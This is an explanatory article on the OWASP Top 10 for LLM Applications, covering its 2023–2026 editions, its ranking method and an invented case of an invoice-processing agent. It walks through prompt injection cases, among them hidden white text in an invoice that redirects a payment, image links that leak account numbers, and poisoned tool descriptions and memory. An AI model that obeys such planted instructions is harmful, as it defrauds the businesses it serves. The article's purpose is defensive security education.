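# Threat lists for LLM applications: the OWASP Top 10, its counterparts and what they leave out

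## What do threat lists for LLM applications describe?

A threat list is a published set of named attacks, weaknesses or risks. Security teams use these lists to decide what to check in a piece of software. Since 2023, several organisations have written them for LLM applications, which send text or other input to a large language model (LLM) and use its output. Customer-service chatbots are LLM applications, and so are agents, in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, queries a database or makes a payment.

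The best-known of these lists is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose latest edition came out in August 2026. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a US nonprofit that dates from December 2001 and supports community projects writing code, documentation and standards for secure software. It is known largely for an older Top 10, for web applications, which first appeared in 2003. According to OWASP's history of the project, the LLM list began in May 2023 with a small group of researchers and practitioners. In March 2025 OWASP renamed the project the GenAI Security Project because it had come to cover much more than one list (OWASP, 2025).

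Volunteers write the material, and the project's charter allows researchers, companies and regulators to take part. Companies also pay to sponsor the work. In the press release announcing the latest edition, OWASP (2026) welcomed four new sponsors, some of which sell protection against the problems on the list. The 30,000 members cited in the release are members on LinkedIn. OWASP says hundreds of experts contributed to the list itself.

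### The parts of an LLM application

In an invented example, a mid-sized company has an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a shared mailbox, looks up the supplier in the accounting system, can edit the supplier's record (including the bank account), and schedules payment of invoices up to €10,000. A person handles larger invoices.

Similar products exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches mailboxes for vendors' invoices, analyses them and shows drafts to supervisors. Microsoft is more cautious than the invented company, though. In its FAQ for the product, Microsoft says that a person must review and approve every draft before posting, and it discusses creating new vendors under the heading of high-risk actions.

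A request begins with user input, which in a chatbot is whatever a person types. In the invoice agent, an incoming email starts the run instead. Microsoft uses a scheduled task that monitors the mailbox and forwards vendors' attachments to the agent. Outside text therefore enters at the first step, and anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write it.

The application puts a system prompt in front of that email, with the developer's standing instructions to extract the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, match them against the records, and never pay more than €10,000. Outsiders don't write this prompt, but they may manage to read it, and the 2026 list has an entry for this problem called hidden context exposure. According to SC Media, a security news site that produced its article on the list in partnership with OWASP, hidden context includes the system prompt, policy information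 and the schemas that describe each tool to the model. OWASP advises assuming that people will discover all of it, keeping passwords out of it, and not using it as the only control on what the application may do. For example, the payment system can reject amounts over €10,000, so that the limit holds even if the model doesn't follow the system prompt.

Next the application may fetch documents from a store and add them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The invoice agent fetches the supplier's contract and the purchase order. Outside text enters here too, which is easy to overlook because the documents sit in the company's own storage. The supplier wrote parts of the contract, and a clerk may have pasted text from a supplier's email into the notes on the purchase order.

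All of this goes into the context window, which is everything the model reads at one time: instructions, user input, retrieved documents and tool results. The model receives it as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates the developer's instructions from a sentence in a stranger's PDF. Model makers train their models to give the instructions more weight, but nothing guarantees that a model will always do so. Prompt injection, the first entry on OWASP's list, is input that exploits this lack of separation to make a model behave in ways the developer did not intend. Outside text has also already shaped the model through its training data.

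A model's output is whatever it returns, which can include prose for a person to read and requests to call tools, such as one to schedule a payment with a supplier number, an amount and a date. The model cannot move money by itself; ordinary code in the application reads the request and carries it out. The output can be checked before it has any effect in the outside world, for example by comparing the account number with last month's.

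The invoice agent has four tools. The mailbox search and the supplier lookup add their results to the context window, where the model reads them before choosing its next step. The other two let the agent act, by editing a supplier record or scheduling a payment. Editing a record can affect every later payment to that supplier, even though it looks milder than scheduling one.

A model also reads the descriptions of its tools. In FinBot, a practice application that OWASP built around a simulated vendor-management platform, participants can see how altered descriptions influence otherwise trusted agents, according to OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026). These tools reach the agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources.

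Many agents also have a memory, which is text that the application stores after one run and places in the context window of a later one. Suppose an agent reads an email on Monday and notes that a supplier has moved to a new bank. On Friday it reads the note as its own, with no sign that the claim came from a stranger. Text therefore both leaves and enters the agent through memory. Similarly, in FinBot, malicious data from one vendor can travel through shared context into the administrators' workflows and other customers' accounts.

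Finally, the tools run with credentials, the accounts or keys that identify the caller to the mail server and the accounting system. Credentials determine which actions can succeed. The accounting system checks whether the agent's account may edit supplier records, but it cannot check who first proposed the edit. Microsoft gives its product its own user identity with assigned permissions, so that an auditor can later tell the agent's actions from a clerk's.

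### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, incident, risk

In security work, these five words name different things, although people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A threat list can be a list of any of these things.

| Term | Meaning | Instance in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A kind of flaw that can occur in many products | A program can change a supplier's bank account and then pay into it, with no second check |
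| Vulnerability | A flaw in a particular system that someone could exploit | At this company any sender's email reaches the agent, and the agent's account has permission to overwrite the bank-account field |
| Attack | A deliberate attempt to exploit a flaw | A fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, with white text on a white background telling the agent to replace the account number |
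| Incident | An event that did harm or came close to it | On 3 March the agent replaces the number and schedules €9,400 to the fraudster's account |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its size | The company puts the chance of such a fraud at 5% a year and the probable loss at €40,000 |

Weaknesses and vulnerabilities have separate public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US research organisation MITRE maintains, held 968 entries when OWASP last revised its web list. CVE, the catalogue of known vulnerabilities in software products, is far larger. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) drew on about 175,000 CVE records that were already linked to a weakness.

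Attacks and incidents can each occur without the other. The fraudster's email is an attack even if it lands in the spam folder and causes no incident. The agent could also cause an incident without any attacker, by misreading €1,200.00 as €120,000 and alarming the finance department.

Unlike the other terms, risk is an estimate, and it depends on who is estimating. With the figures in the table, the expected loss is 0.05 × €40,000 = €2,000 a year. If the company lowers the payment limit to €1,000, the expected loss falls, although the flaw remains. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Application Security Risks* (2017) set out the components of risk for the web list. An organisation estimates likelihood from the threat agent (who might attack), the attack vector (the path they take) and the weakness, then combines it with the technical and business impact. OWASP graded four factors from 1 to 3: how easy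 the weakness is to exploit, how widespread it is, how easily people can detect it, and how severe the technical impact is. It left the threat agents and the business impact for each organisation to fill in. Its example was a content management system that one organisation uses for public information and a health system uses for patient records, where the same software carries very different risks.

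A published list can therefore give only part of a risk. Because it ranks risks rather than incidents, a problem can rank high even when few cases have been recorded. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection kept first place in August 2026 although the number of recorded incidents was relatively low. The low number doesn't contradict that ranking, though the ranking may still be wrong.

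### Why entries overlap

OWASP calls all ten entries on its LLM list risks, but their names fit different rows of the table above. Prompt injection and data and model poisoning are attacks. Excessive agency is a design weakness in which an application is given more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are outcomes, and either can have several causes.

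A single event can then belong under more than one entry. The fraud of 3 March started with prompt injection and succeeded because of excessive agency. OWASP's own examples overlap in the same way. In *LLM08*, the excessive-agency entry in the 2023 edition, a malicious email tricks an assistant with access to a user's mailbox into sending spam from it. OWASP offers three ways to avoid this: give the assistant a plugin that can only read mail, log in to the mail service with read-only permission, or make the user press "send" on every message. All three leave the injection possible but keep the assistant from sending mail on its own.

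Because the entries overlap, developers may fix the same incident differently. A developer who files the March fraud under prompt injection alone will probably look for a filter that catches hidden text, while one who files it under excessive agency will take away the agent's permission to edit bank accounts. The overlap also makes counts unreliable. If one analyst files the fraud under both entries and another under only one, their totals will differ even though they looked at the same event, and the shares for the ten entries can add up to more than 100%.

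OWASP's web project has dealt with this problem for longer. In the 2025 edition, its editors call it "basically impossible" to make ten categories without some overlap, and they separate root causes, such as a cryptographic failure, from symptoms, such as the exposure of sensitive data. They prefer root causes where possible because developers can find and fix a cause. Sensitive information disclosure, the second entry on the 2026 LLM list, is a symptom by that standard. There is still a case for keeping it, because a manager recognises leaked customer data at once and an LLM application can leak it in many ways that no single cause covers.

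### Three kinds of list and their uses

How much the overlap matters depends on the kind of list. A ranked awareness list, such as OWASP's, covers a small number of problems and is meant to teach people what can go wrong and where to look first. It does little harm if a developer meets the invoice fraud under two headings in such a list. OWASP (2026) promises explanations, attack scenarios and remedies for developers, architects and security teams in the 2026 edition. FinBot also teaches, by letting people attack a simulated invoice system, with each challenge mapped to OWASP's lists.

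Catalogues of attacker techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS, do not rank their entries. They suit threat modelling, in which a team goes through a design and asks what an attacker could do at each point where text enters the system or the system takes an action. Testers can also try the techniques one by one on the finished system. Overlap between entries does little harm, since a real attack usually combines several techniques.

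A taxonomy with exclusive classes is stricter, since it aims to assign each case to exactly one class by a stated rule. Anyone who wants to count attacks or compare studies needs something like it. The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, although real attacks do not always fit a single class. Such a taxonomy does not show which class a company should worry about first.

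Awareness lists are least suited to compliance, which means showing an auditor or a customer that a system meets stated requirements. Organisations have still used the web Top 10 for this purpose. OWASP (2017) noted that the payment-card industry's security standard (PCI DSS) and the US Federal Trade Commission referred to the list. In its guidance on using the web list as a standard, however, OWASP describes it as "primarily an awareness document" and rates it entry level for training and a "bare minimum" for code review and penetration testing. For anything an auditor must verify, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, whose requirements can be tested one by one. It also discourages vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, because it considers such claims untrue.

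The difficulty comes partly from the breadth of the categories. The web list began as a set of vulnerabilities to fix immediately, according to the security firm NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), and its categories have since become broader and less concrete. The ten categories in the 2025 edition cover 248 separate weaknesses. The difficulty also comes from risks that most forms of testing can't detect, such as OWASP's example of insecure design.

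That guidance concerns the 2021 web list, but the problem also applies to LLM applications. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to limit an agent's functions to the minimum necessary. A scanning tool can list every permission the invoice agent holds, but someone in the finance department has to decide whether paying invoices requires the right to edit bank accounts, because that depends on how the company works.

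## How has the OWASP list changed since 2023?

OWASP has published three editions of the list, labeled 2023, 2025 and 2026. Eight of the ten entries in the 2026 edition go back to 2023, though some have been renamed. Their order has changed a good deal, and OWASP now sends readers to a second list for many agent risks.

### Drafts and versions in 2023

The list began largely as text from a language model. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, project founder Steve Wilson recalls showing his list to the author of OWASP's original web Top 10 to find out whether it was worth pursuing. He didn't mention that it was "primarily machine generated", and the author encouraged him.

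The security company Trend Micro dates OWASP's first draft to May 2023. Chopskie (2023) lists its ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*. Five could have come from a list for ordinary web applications: inadequate sandboxing, unauthorised code execution, server-side request forgery (making a server send requests on an attacker's behalf), insufficient access controls and improper error handling. The others were prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance, inadequate AI alignment and training data poisoning. Chopskie calls this draft version 0.5, but the version 0.5 that OWASP (2023) published on 1 July has different entries. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* presents the earlier entries as the first draft, which fits Trend Micro's dating.

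Version 0.5, the July draft, treated several of the web flaws as consequences of other entries instead of listing them separately. Its new second entry, insecure output handling, covered applications that accept a model's output without scrutiny, and OWASP named server-side request forgery and remote code execution among the possible results. The draft also introduced denial of service, supply chain (flaws in models, data and software from third parties) and, in eighth place, excessive agency. Two more entries, permission issues and insecure plugins, concerned plugins, the add-ons that connected the chatbots of 2023 to outside services. Plugins were an early form of what developers now usually call tools.

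Model theft had joined the list by version 0.9, which OWASP (2023) treated as its release candidate. Version 1.0 followed on 1 August, according to slides from OWASP (2023). Version 1.1 followed on 16 October and kept the same ten entries. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), the contributors dealt with 35 suggestions, revised the examples, streamlined the definitions and clarified the differences between related risks. They also added the project's first diagram of where the risks arise in a typical application.

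Version 1.1 distinguishes insecure output handling from overreliance. Insecure output handling occurs when an application passes output to another program without checking it, and overreliance occurs when people or systems depend too much on the output being accurate (OWASP, 2023). If the invoice agent returns a database command in place of an account number and the accounting system runs it, that is insecure output handling. It is overreliance if a clerk approves a well-formed but wrong amount from the agent without looking at it.

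### The 2025 edition

OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition on 19 November 2024. It added two subjects: vector and embedding weaknesses, and system prompt leakage. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that many RAG applications use to find relevant documents. Members had asked for guidance on RAG, which had become a core practice by then. They had also asked for an entry on system prompt leakage, after incidents showed that developers could not count on system prompts staying secret.

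Excessive agency has been on the list since 2023, when it was LLM08, although SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions* includes it among the new entries of 2025. Version 1.1 of the 2023 list attributed it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, the causes OWASP still names. OWASP's announcement says the 2025 edition "expanded" the entry because developers were giving models more autonomy with less human oversight. The contributors had identified the problem before agents became common; Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in the list's early days were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools.

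### The 2026 edition

OWASP's resource page for the 2026 edition is dated 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. OWASP formally announced the edition on 2 September and reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. It added no new subject this time. It widened several entries, renamed one and changed the order, for the first time weighing incident records alongside its contributors' votes.

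The table follows every entry through the three editions. The number before each name is its rank.

| 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt injection | 1 Prompt injection | 1 Prompt injection |
| 6 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 Sensitive information disclosure |
| 8 Excessive agency | 6 Excessive agency | 3 Excessive agency |
| 5 Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3 Supply chain | 4 Supply chain |
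| 3 Training data poisoning | 4 Data and model poisoning (renamed) | 5 Data and model poisoning |
| 4 Model denial of service; 10 Model theft | 10 Unbounded consumption (combines the two) | 6 Unbounded consumption |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation (renamed and reworked) | 7 Misinformation |
| No entry | 7 System prompt leakage (new) | 8 Hidden context exposure (renamed and widened) |
| No entry | 8 Vector and embedding weaknesses (new) | 9 Vector and embedding weaknesses |
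| 2 Insecure output handling | 5 Improper output handling (renamed) | 10 Improper output handling |
| 7 Insecure plugin design | No entry | No entry |

Four entries account for the change in order between 2025 and 2026: excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling. The other six are in the same order relative to each other in both editions. Unbounded consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) instead names excessive agency, which rose three places, although the same article lists unbounded consumption as up from tenth. Invicti's claim would be true of the period since 2023, over which excessive agency has risen five places, more than any other entry.

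Sensitive information disclosure kept second place. It occurs when an application exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The invoice agent would do this if it answered one supplier's question by revealing another supplier's prices.

Improper output handling has fallen furthest, from second place in 2023 to tenth in 2026. It means that an application passes a model's output to another program, or displays it, without adequate checks. Invicti reports that the 2026 list widened the entry to include terminals that act on control codes in the output and programs that automatically load links in it. Automatic loading can leak data without anyone clicking. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice that make an agent add an image link to its daily summary for the finance department, with suppliers' account numbers in the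 link's address. When a clerk opens the summary, the mail program requests the image and thereby sends the numbers to the attacker's server.

Improper output handling fell from fifth place in 2025 to tenth, and all five entries that were below it are now above it. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because other risks had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". The lower rank is therefore not a reason for developers to skip the entry if their application shows or executes model output.

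The 2026 edition also opens with a new message. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth sees this as a change from the previous edition, which he told ReversingLabs still left some hope of a model that would resist being fooled.

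The 2023 text was already fairly pessimistic, however. In version 1.1, OWASP wrote that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM" and told developers to treat the model as an untrusted user. This containment advice therefore predates the 2026 edition, which mainly gives it more prominence. Wilson remembers a more hopeful mood in 2023, when prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Careful programming can largely prevent SQL injection.

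### What became of four entries from 2023

Model denial of service became unbounded consumption. The 2023 entry covered attackers who slow down a service or raise its bill by sending the model requests that need a lot of computing. OWASP said in 2024 that the new entry also covered resource management and unexpected costs. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls attacks that drive up costs "denial of wallet" and notes that a prompt demanding a minimum answer length can be enough.

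In 2026, unbounded consumption means that an application allows excessive, uncontrolled use of a model, so that attackers can disrupt the service, run up costs or clone the model. Invicti says the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where the attacker pays almost nothing for a request that costs the victim a lot. Chains of tools and models that reason at length before answering widen the gap. Limiting the number of requests gives little protection against this. If the invoice agent accepts at most 100 emails an hour, a one-page invoice and a 600-page PDF each count as one, though the model has to read about 600 times as much text for the PDF. OWASP recommends limits based on the amount of text processed, spending caps, and automatic cut-offs for agents.

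These limits also help when no one is attacking. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can.

Model theft moved into the same entry in the 2025 edition, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and the 2026 definition still includes cloning. Cloning fits there because a thief can copy a model's behaviour by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, which a cap on use makes harder. But the 2023 entry also covered unauthorised access to the model itself. That kind of theft fits poorly under the new heading, because downloading the model's files from a server consumes hardly anything. This change probably matters little to a company that rents its model from a provider and has no files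 to lose.

OWASP renamed its overreliance entry "misinformation" in 2025. In 2023, it had blamed people or systems that depended on a model without oversight. According to Invicti, the 2025 entry still dealt mostly with users who trusted fluent output too much. The 2026 edition defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

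The new name also shifts attention to different remedies. A company worried about overreliance will tell its clerks to check the agent's work. OWASP's advice on misinformation includes basing output on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The application can do this without a clerk watching, for instance by comparing every invoice total with the purchase order before scheduling payment.

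Insecure plugin design has no clear successor in the 2025 list. The 2023 entry covered plugins that accepted unsafe input or had too little access control, the same problems covered by the two plugin entries in the July draft. SecureLayer7 says that OWASP merged the entry into existing categories but doesn't specify which ones, and OWASP's announcement of the 2025 edition doesn't mention it.

A flaw of this kind can still fit under other headings. Suppose the invoice agent's supplier lookup accepts any text and passes it straight to the database. A developer could file this under improper output handling, because the model's output goes unchecked, or under excessive agency if the lookup can also change records. If another company supplied the tool, supply chain would fit as well. OWASP's July draft had already placed a malicious plugin under both supply chain and plugins. The list no longer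 has an entry addressed to the person who writes the tool. In the project's newsletter, OWASP (2024) called the 2025 edition "a top list, not an everything list", so a missing entry does not imply that the problem has gone away.

### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The name "system prompt leakage" did not suit its entry very well, because OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk. One example is a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits a customer's transactions to $5,000 a day. As with the invoice agent's €10,000 limit, knowing the figure helps an attacker get round it only if nothing outside the model enforces it. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules without seeing the exact wording, by using the application and watching how it responds.

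The name was also too narrow, because the system prompt is only one part of the hidden context. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, the 2026 entry covers cases where an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs any of that context, including text the application has retrieved.

In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, the attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the tools. The attacker can then name the exact function to call in the next injection, even though no password has leaked and no rule has been broken. Someone who learned how the invoice agent works could write an email that names the tool for editing supplier records. If they also knew the €10,000 limit, they would send a bill for slightly less, like the €9,400 one in the March fraud.

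The severity of such a leak therefore depends on what it makes possible. According to SecureFlag, severity ranges from informational, when the context holds no secrets or security rules, to critical, when it contains passwords or when the application depends on secrecy to control access. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure as amplifying other risks. The new name corrects the old one's scope but still draws attention to the leak, even though the remedy is mostly to move secrets and controls elsewhere.

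### The model as component and as actor

The 2026 edition covers the model as a component inside an application. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, say the risk moves to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications when the model "becomes an actor", meaning that it can use tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. OWASP first published the agentic list in December 2025.

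This scope is narrower than before, since OWASP's announcement of the 2025 edition explicitly included agentic applications among those the list served. The new boundary is also imprecise. The invoice agent is plainly an actor, because it has tools, a memory and the power to schedule payments. A chatbot that looks up the status of an order has a tool but may have no memory and change nothing, and it is unclear from the passage whether an application needs all three features to count as an actor. Excessive agency also remains third on the component list, although the entry is about what an application lets a model do.

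Security vendors have drawn different advice from this. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests working out which list "governs" by asking of each component whether it can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to. Invicti says that anyone whose system is close to being an agent needs both lists, and reports that OWASP considers neither complete alone. Invicti adds that the entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the agentic list.

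Invicti's reading is safer for the invoice company. The company's agent takes actions, but it still places retrieved documents in a context window and passes model output to an accounting system, and the risks of both remain when the model gets a memory. Mend.io's questions are still useful for identifying which systems need the second list as well as the first.

### One appendix for nine frameworks

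Security teams often have to relate a risk on OWASP's list to another catalogue that their company or auditor already uses. In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to related frameworks. OWASP replaced these in 2026 with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti names:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI
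- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body
- OWASP's own Agentic Top 10, GenAI Data Security guidance and AI Vulnerability Scoring System

Invicti calls all nine frameworks external, but three come from OWASP, so the appendix connects the list with six frameworks from other organisations. Of these, CWE describes weaknesses, ATT&CK describes attackers' techniques, and the CSA matrix sets out controls, which are measures that reduce a risk. A match in the appendix points readers to related material but doesn't mean that the two entries are equivalent. If the invoice company uses the CSA matrix, it can look up the controls related to excessive agency, but it still has to decide whether they would have stopped the March fraud.

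The appendix lets OWASP maintain the mappings in one place instead of ten. It also states which version of each framework OWASP used, so a reader can check a reference even after the framework has changed. But the mappings will become outdated as new versions of the frameworks come out, so a company that follows a newer version has to check that the reference still holds.

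## What decides the order of the OWASP list?

OWASP ordered the 2026 list by combining a vote among practitioners, weighted at three quarters, with records of past incidents, weighted at one quarter. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that there was enough data to factor into the decision. The project leads deliberately kept the incident records' weight low, and Help Net Security quotes them as saying that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.

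Some entries rank similarly in the vote and the data, but prompt injection ranks so differently in the two that its first place depends on exactly how OWASP combined them.

### The vote and the records

According to Help Net Security, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. A voter could take "matter most" to mean most likely or most damaging. Advait Patel, the cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about and focused on. Habit may also influence the vote, since many voters will have learned the subject from a list that already put prompt injection first.

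Some voters may also have a commercial interest in the result. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson, who led the project with Rock Lambros, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind when Wilson writes about the list. In its press release, OWASP doesn't say how many of the list's contributors voted or who they work for.

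The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records and left out the other 1,075, about 14%, which lacked enough detail.

OWASP calls all of these records incidents, but researchers often report vulnerabilities before any attacker has used them, so the collection probably includes both. Patel describes the data as showing what has caused real-world harm, a description that fits the AI-harm database better than the other sources. A breakdown of the records by source would help.

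The press release and the OWASP resource page don't give that breakdown, the formula, the number of voters or the classifiers' error rate. The accounts by Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine, Invicti and ReversingLabs don't either, so anyone who wants to check the order would need to look for these details in the full document.

The error rate matters most for rare categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 6,639 records really concern prompt injection, and that the classifiers recognise 70% of them but also mistake 2% of the other 6,439 records for prompt injection. They would report 140 + 129 = 269 cases, and nearly half of those would be wrong. In a category with 2,000 true cases, the same rates would make only about 6% of the reported cases wrong.

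### What averaging the ranks would give

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incidents alone. This implies that OWASP compared more than ten categories.

The simplest way to combine the vote and the data would be to average each entry's two ranks, giving the vote three times the weight of the data. The table does this for four entries, and a lower average means a higher place. The ranks in its second and third columns are assumptions chosen to fit what OWASP and others have said about the entries, so the calculation is only illustrative.

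| Entry | Assumed rank in the vote | Assumed rank in the data | Weighted average | Actual place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.00 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.00 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.00 | 7 |

On these assumptions prompt injection would come third. Even if it ranked eleventh in the data, its best possible rank, its average would only improve to 3.50. If voters put sensitive information disclosure second, it would have to rank ninth or lower in the data to fall behind prompt injection. But OWASP says practitioners' perception of sensitive information disclosure corresponds closely to the evidence. So OWASP almost certainly didn't order the list by averaging the ranks.

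It may have averaged scores instead. Unlike ranks, scores show how far apart the entries are. If, on a scale from 0 to 100, prompt injection got 95 in the vote and 5 in the data, and sensitive information disclosure got 65 and 80, the totals would be 72.5 and 68.75, and prompt injection would come first. Because the vote weighs three times as much as the data, prompt injection's lead in the vote has to be more than a third of its deficit in the data. In this example, a 30-point lead is enough to offset the 75-point deficit, but a 20-point lead would not be. First place is therefore compatible with the stated weights if voters put prompt injection far ahead of everything else.

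The method may also have limited how far the data could move an entry. Help Net Security and ReversingLabs both report that the data's quarter-weight was enough to shift an entry by a tier when vote and data were far apart, but neither explains what a tier is. Such a limit doesn't obviously explain prompt injection's position, though, because its vote and data ranks were very far apart and it did not move at all.

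The project leads may also have used their judgment after the calculation. Invicti's account suggests this, since it calls OWASP's explanation for the low incident count the main reason prompt injection kept first place. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determines every final ranking, which leaves less room for manual correction.

If the leads set the data aside to put prompt injection first, its place depends on OWASP being right about why the record contains so few cases. The entry would stay first even if OWASP were wrong about that, provided the scores alone put it there.

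### Misinformation, high in the data and low in the vote

Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, which lifted the entry two places to seventh. Invicti calls the gap between these two rankings the widest on the list, although prompt injection's gap is at least ten places and must be nearly as wide.

Invicti takes the gap as a sign that practitioners underestimate the problem. It says they still think of people reading answers in a chat window, although a wrong output can now trigger a wrong action. It calls the two-place rise "probably still conservative".

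The data might also overstate misinformation. A database of AI harms will tend to collect failures that outsiders can see, such as a false answer given to a customer. The 2026 definition is broad enough that merely incomplete output can count. And unless OWASP adjusted for severity, three hours that an engineer wastes on an imaginary bug count as much as the €9,400 that the invoice company lost in March. A voter who ranks misinformation low may know that it is common but think that most cases do little damage.

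OWASP gives a reason to discount the low count for prompt injection, but no published account describes a similar check on the high count for misinformation. The misinformation count may deserve more trust, but OWASP would need to examine the size of the harms to show that.

The accounts also differ on which entry shows the closest agreement between the vote and the data. Invicti says the two fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says in OWASP's press release that they agree most clearly on excessive agency, and Invicti says much the same later in its article. Publishing both sets of ranks would settle the question.

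### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the scarcity of recorded prompt injections to what it calls a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, gives a more specific cause, the filters that companies have installed on a large scale.

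Part of this is surely true. If the invoice company's mail filter removes a PDF with hidden white text, nobody would enter the attempt in a public database. The same goes for an attack that fools the model but achieves nothing, because the record of it stays in the company's own logs. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that when a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry".

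But the explanation is hard to reconcile with other things that OWASP and its contributors say about prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, so defence can't be what keeps those cases out of the record. OWASP's own wording refers only to "mature teams". Less mature teams' agents should still be falling for injected instructions, so some other reason must account for the missing records.

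Sensitive information disclosure is a further reason for doubt, because it ranks about as high in the data as in the vote, even though companies also work hard to prevent leaks of personal data and passwords. Heavy spending on defence evidently isn't enough by itself to give a category a low rank in the data.

### Other reasons for a low count

The choice of databases could produce a low count even if defences had no effect. Vulnerability databases catalogue flaws in products, so a flaw in a software maker's assistant can get an entry once the maker announces it and releases a fix. The invoice company's vulnerability lies in how it set up its own agent. Nobody can patch that with an update, and it has no obvious place in a product catalogue. Reporting rules may not fill the gap because, as Constantin notes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent.

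The classifiers could also have filed prompt injections under other headings. OWASP's document includes a diagram that arranges the ten entries in three rings. DCOD describes prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning as entry points in the outer ring, and data leakage, overconsumption and misinformation as impacts at the centre. Excessive agency and three other entries are in the middle ring and make an attack worse. A single attack can pass through all three rings.

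Suppose each record gets one label, and the classifier chooses the label that fits the harm described in the record. A short public report of the March fraud would probably describe a company's AI agent paying €9,400 into the wrong account, and the classifier would file it under excessive agency. Impacts would then gain records at the expense of entry points. The known results fit this pattern, since misinformation and sensitive information disclosure are both impacts and both do well in the data. They don't prove it, because the accounts don't include the data rankings for supply chain and poisoning. High rankings for those two entry points would weaken the pattern. The accounts also don't specify whether a record could have more than one label.

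Victims may not report the attack, or may never find out about it. The invoice company will notice when the real supplier complains about an unpaid bill. It will call the bank and perhaps the police, who will treat the case as payment fraud. To identify a prompt injection, someone has to open the original PDF and find the white text. Even then, the company has little reason to report it to a public database.

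All of these explanations, including OWASP's, imply that the count understates the danger. Voters could therefore be right to put prompt injection first, even if defences explain few of the missing cases. But the count may also be low because attackers rarely use the method, which would weaken the case for ranking it first. A criminal who wants a company to pay the wrong account can still send a clerk a fake invoice, which requires no knowledge of the company's agent.

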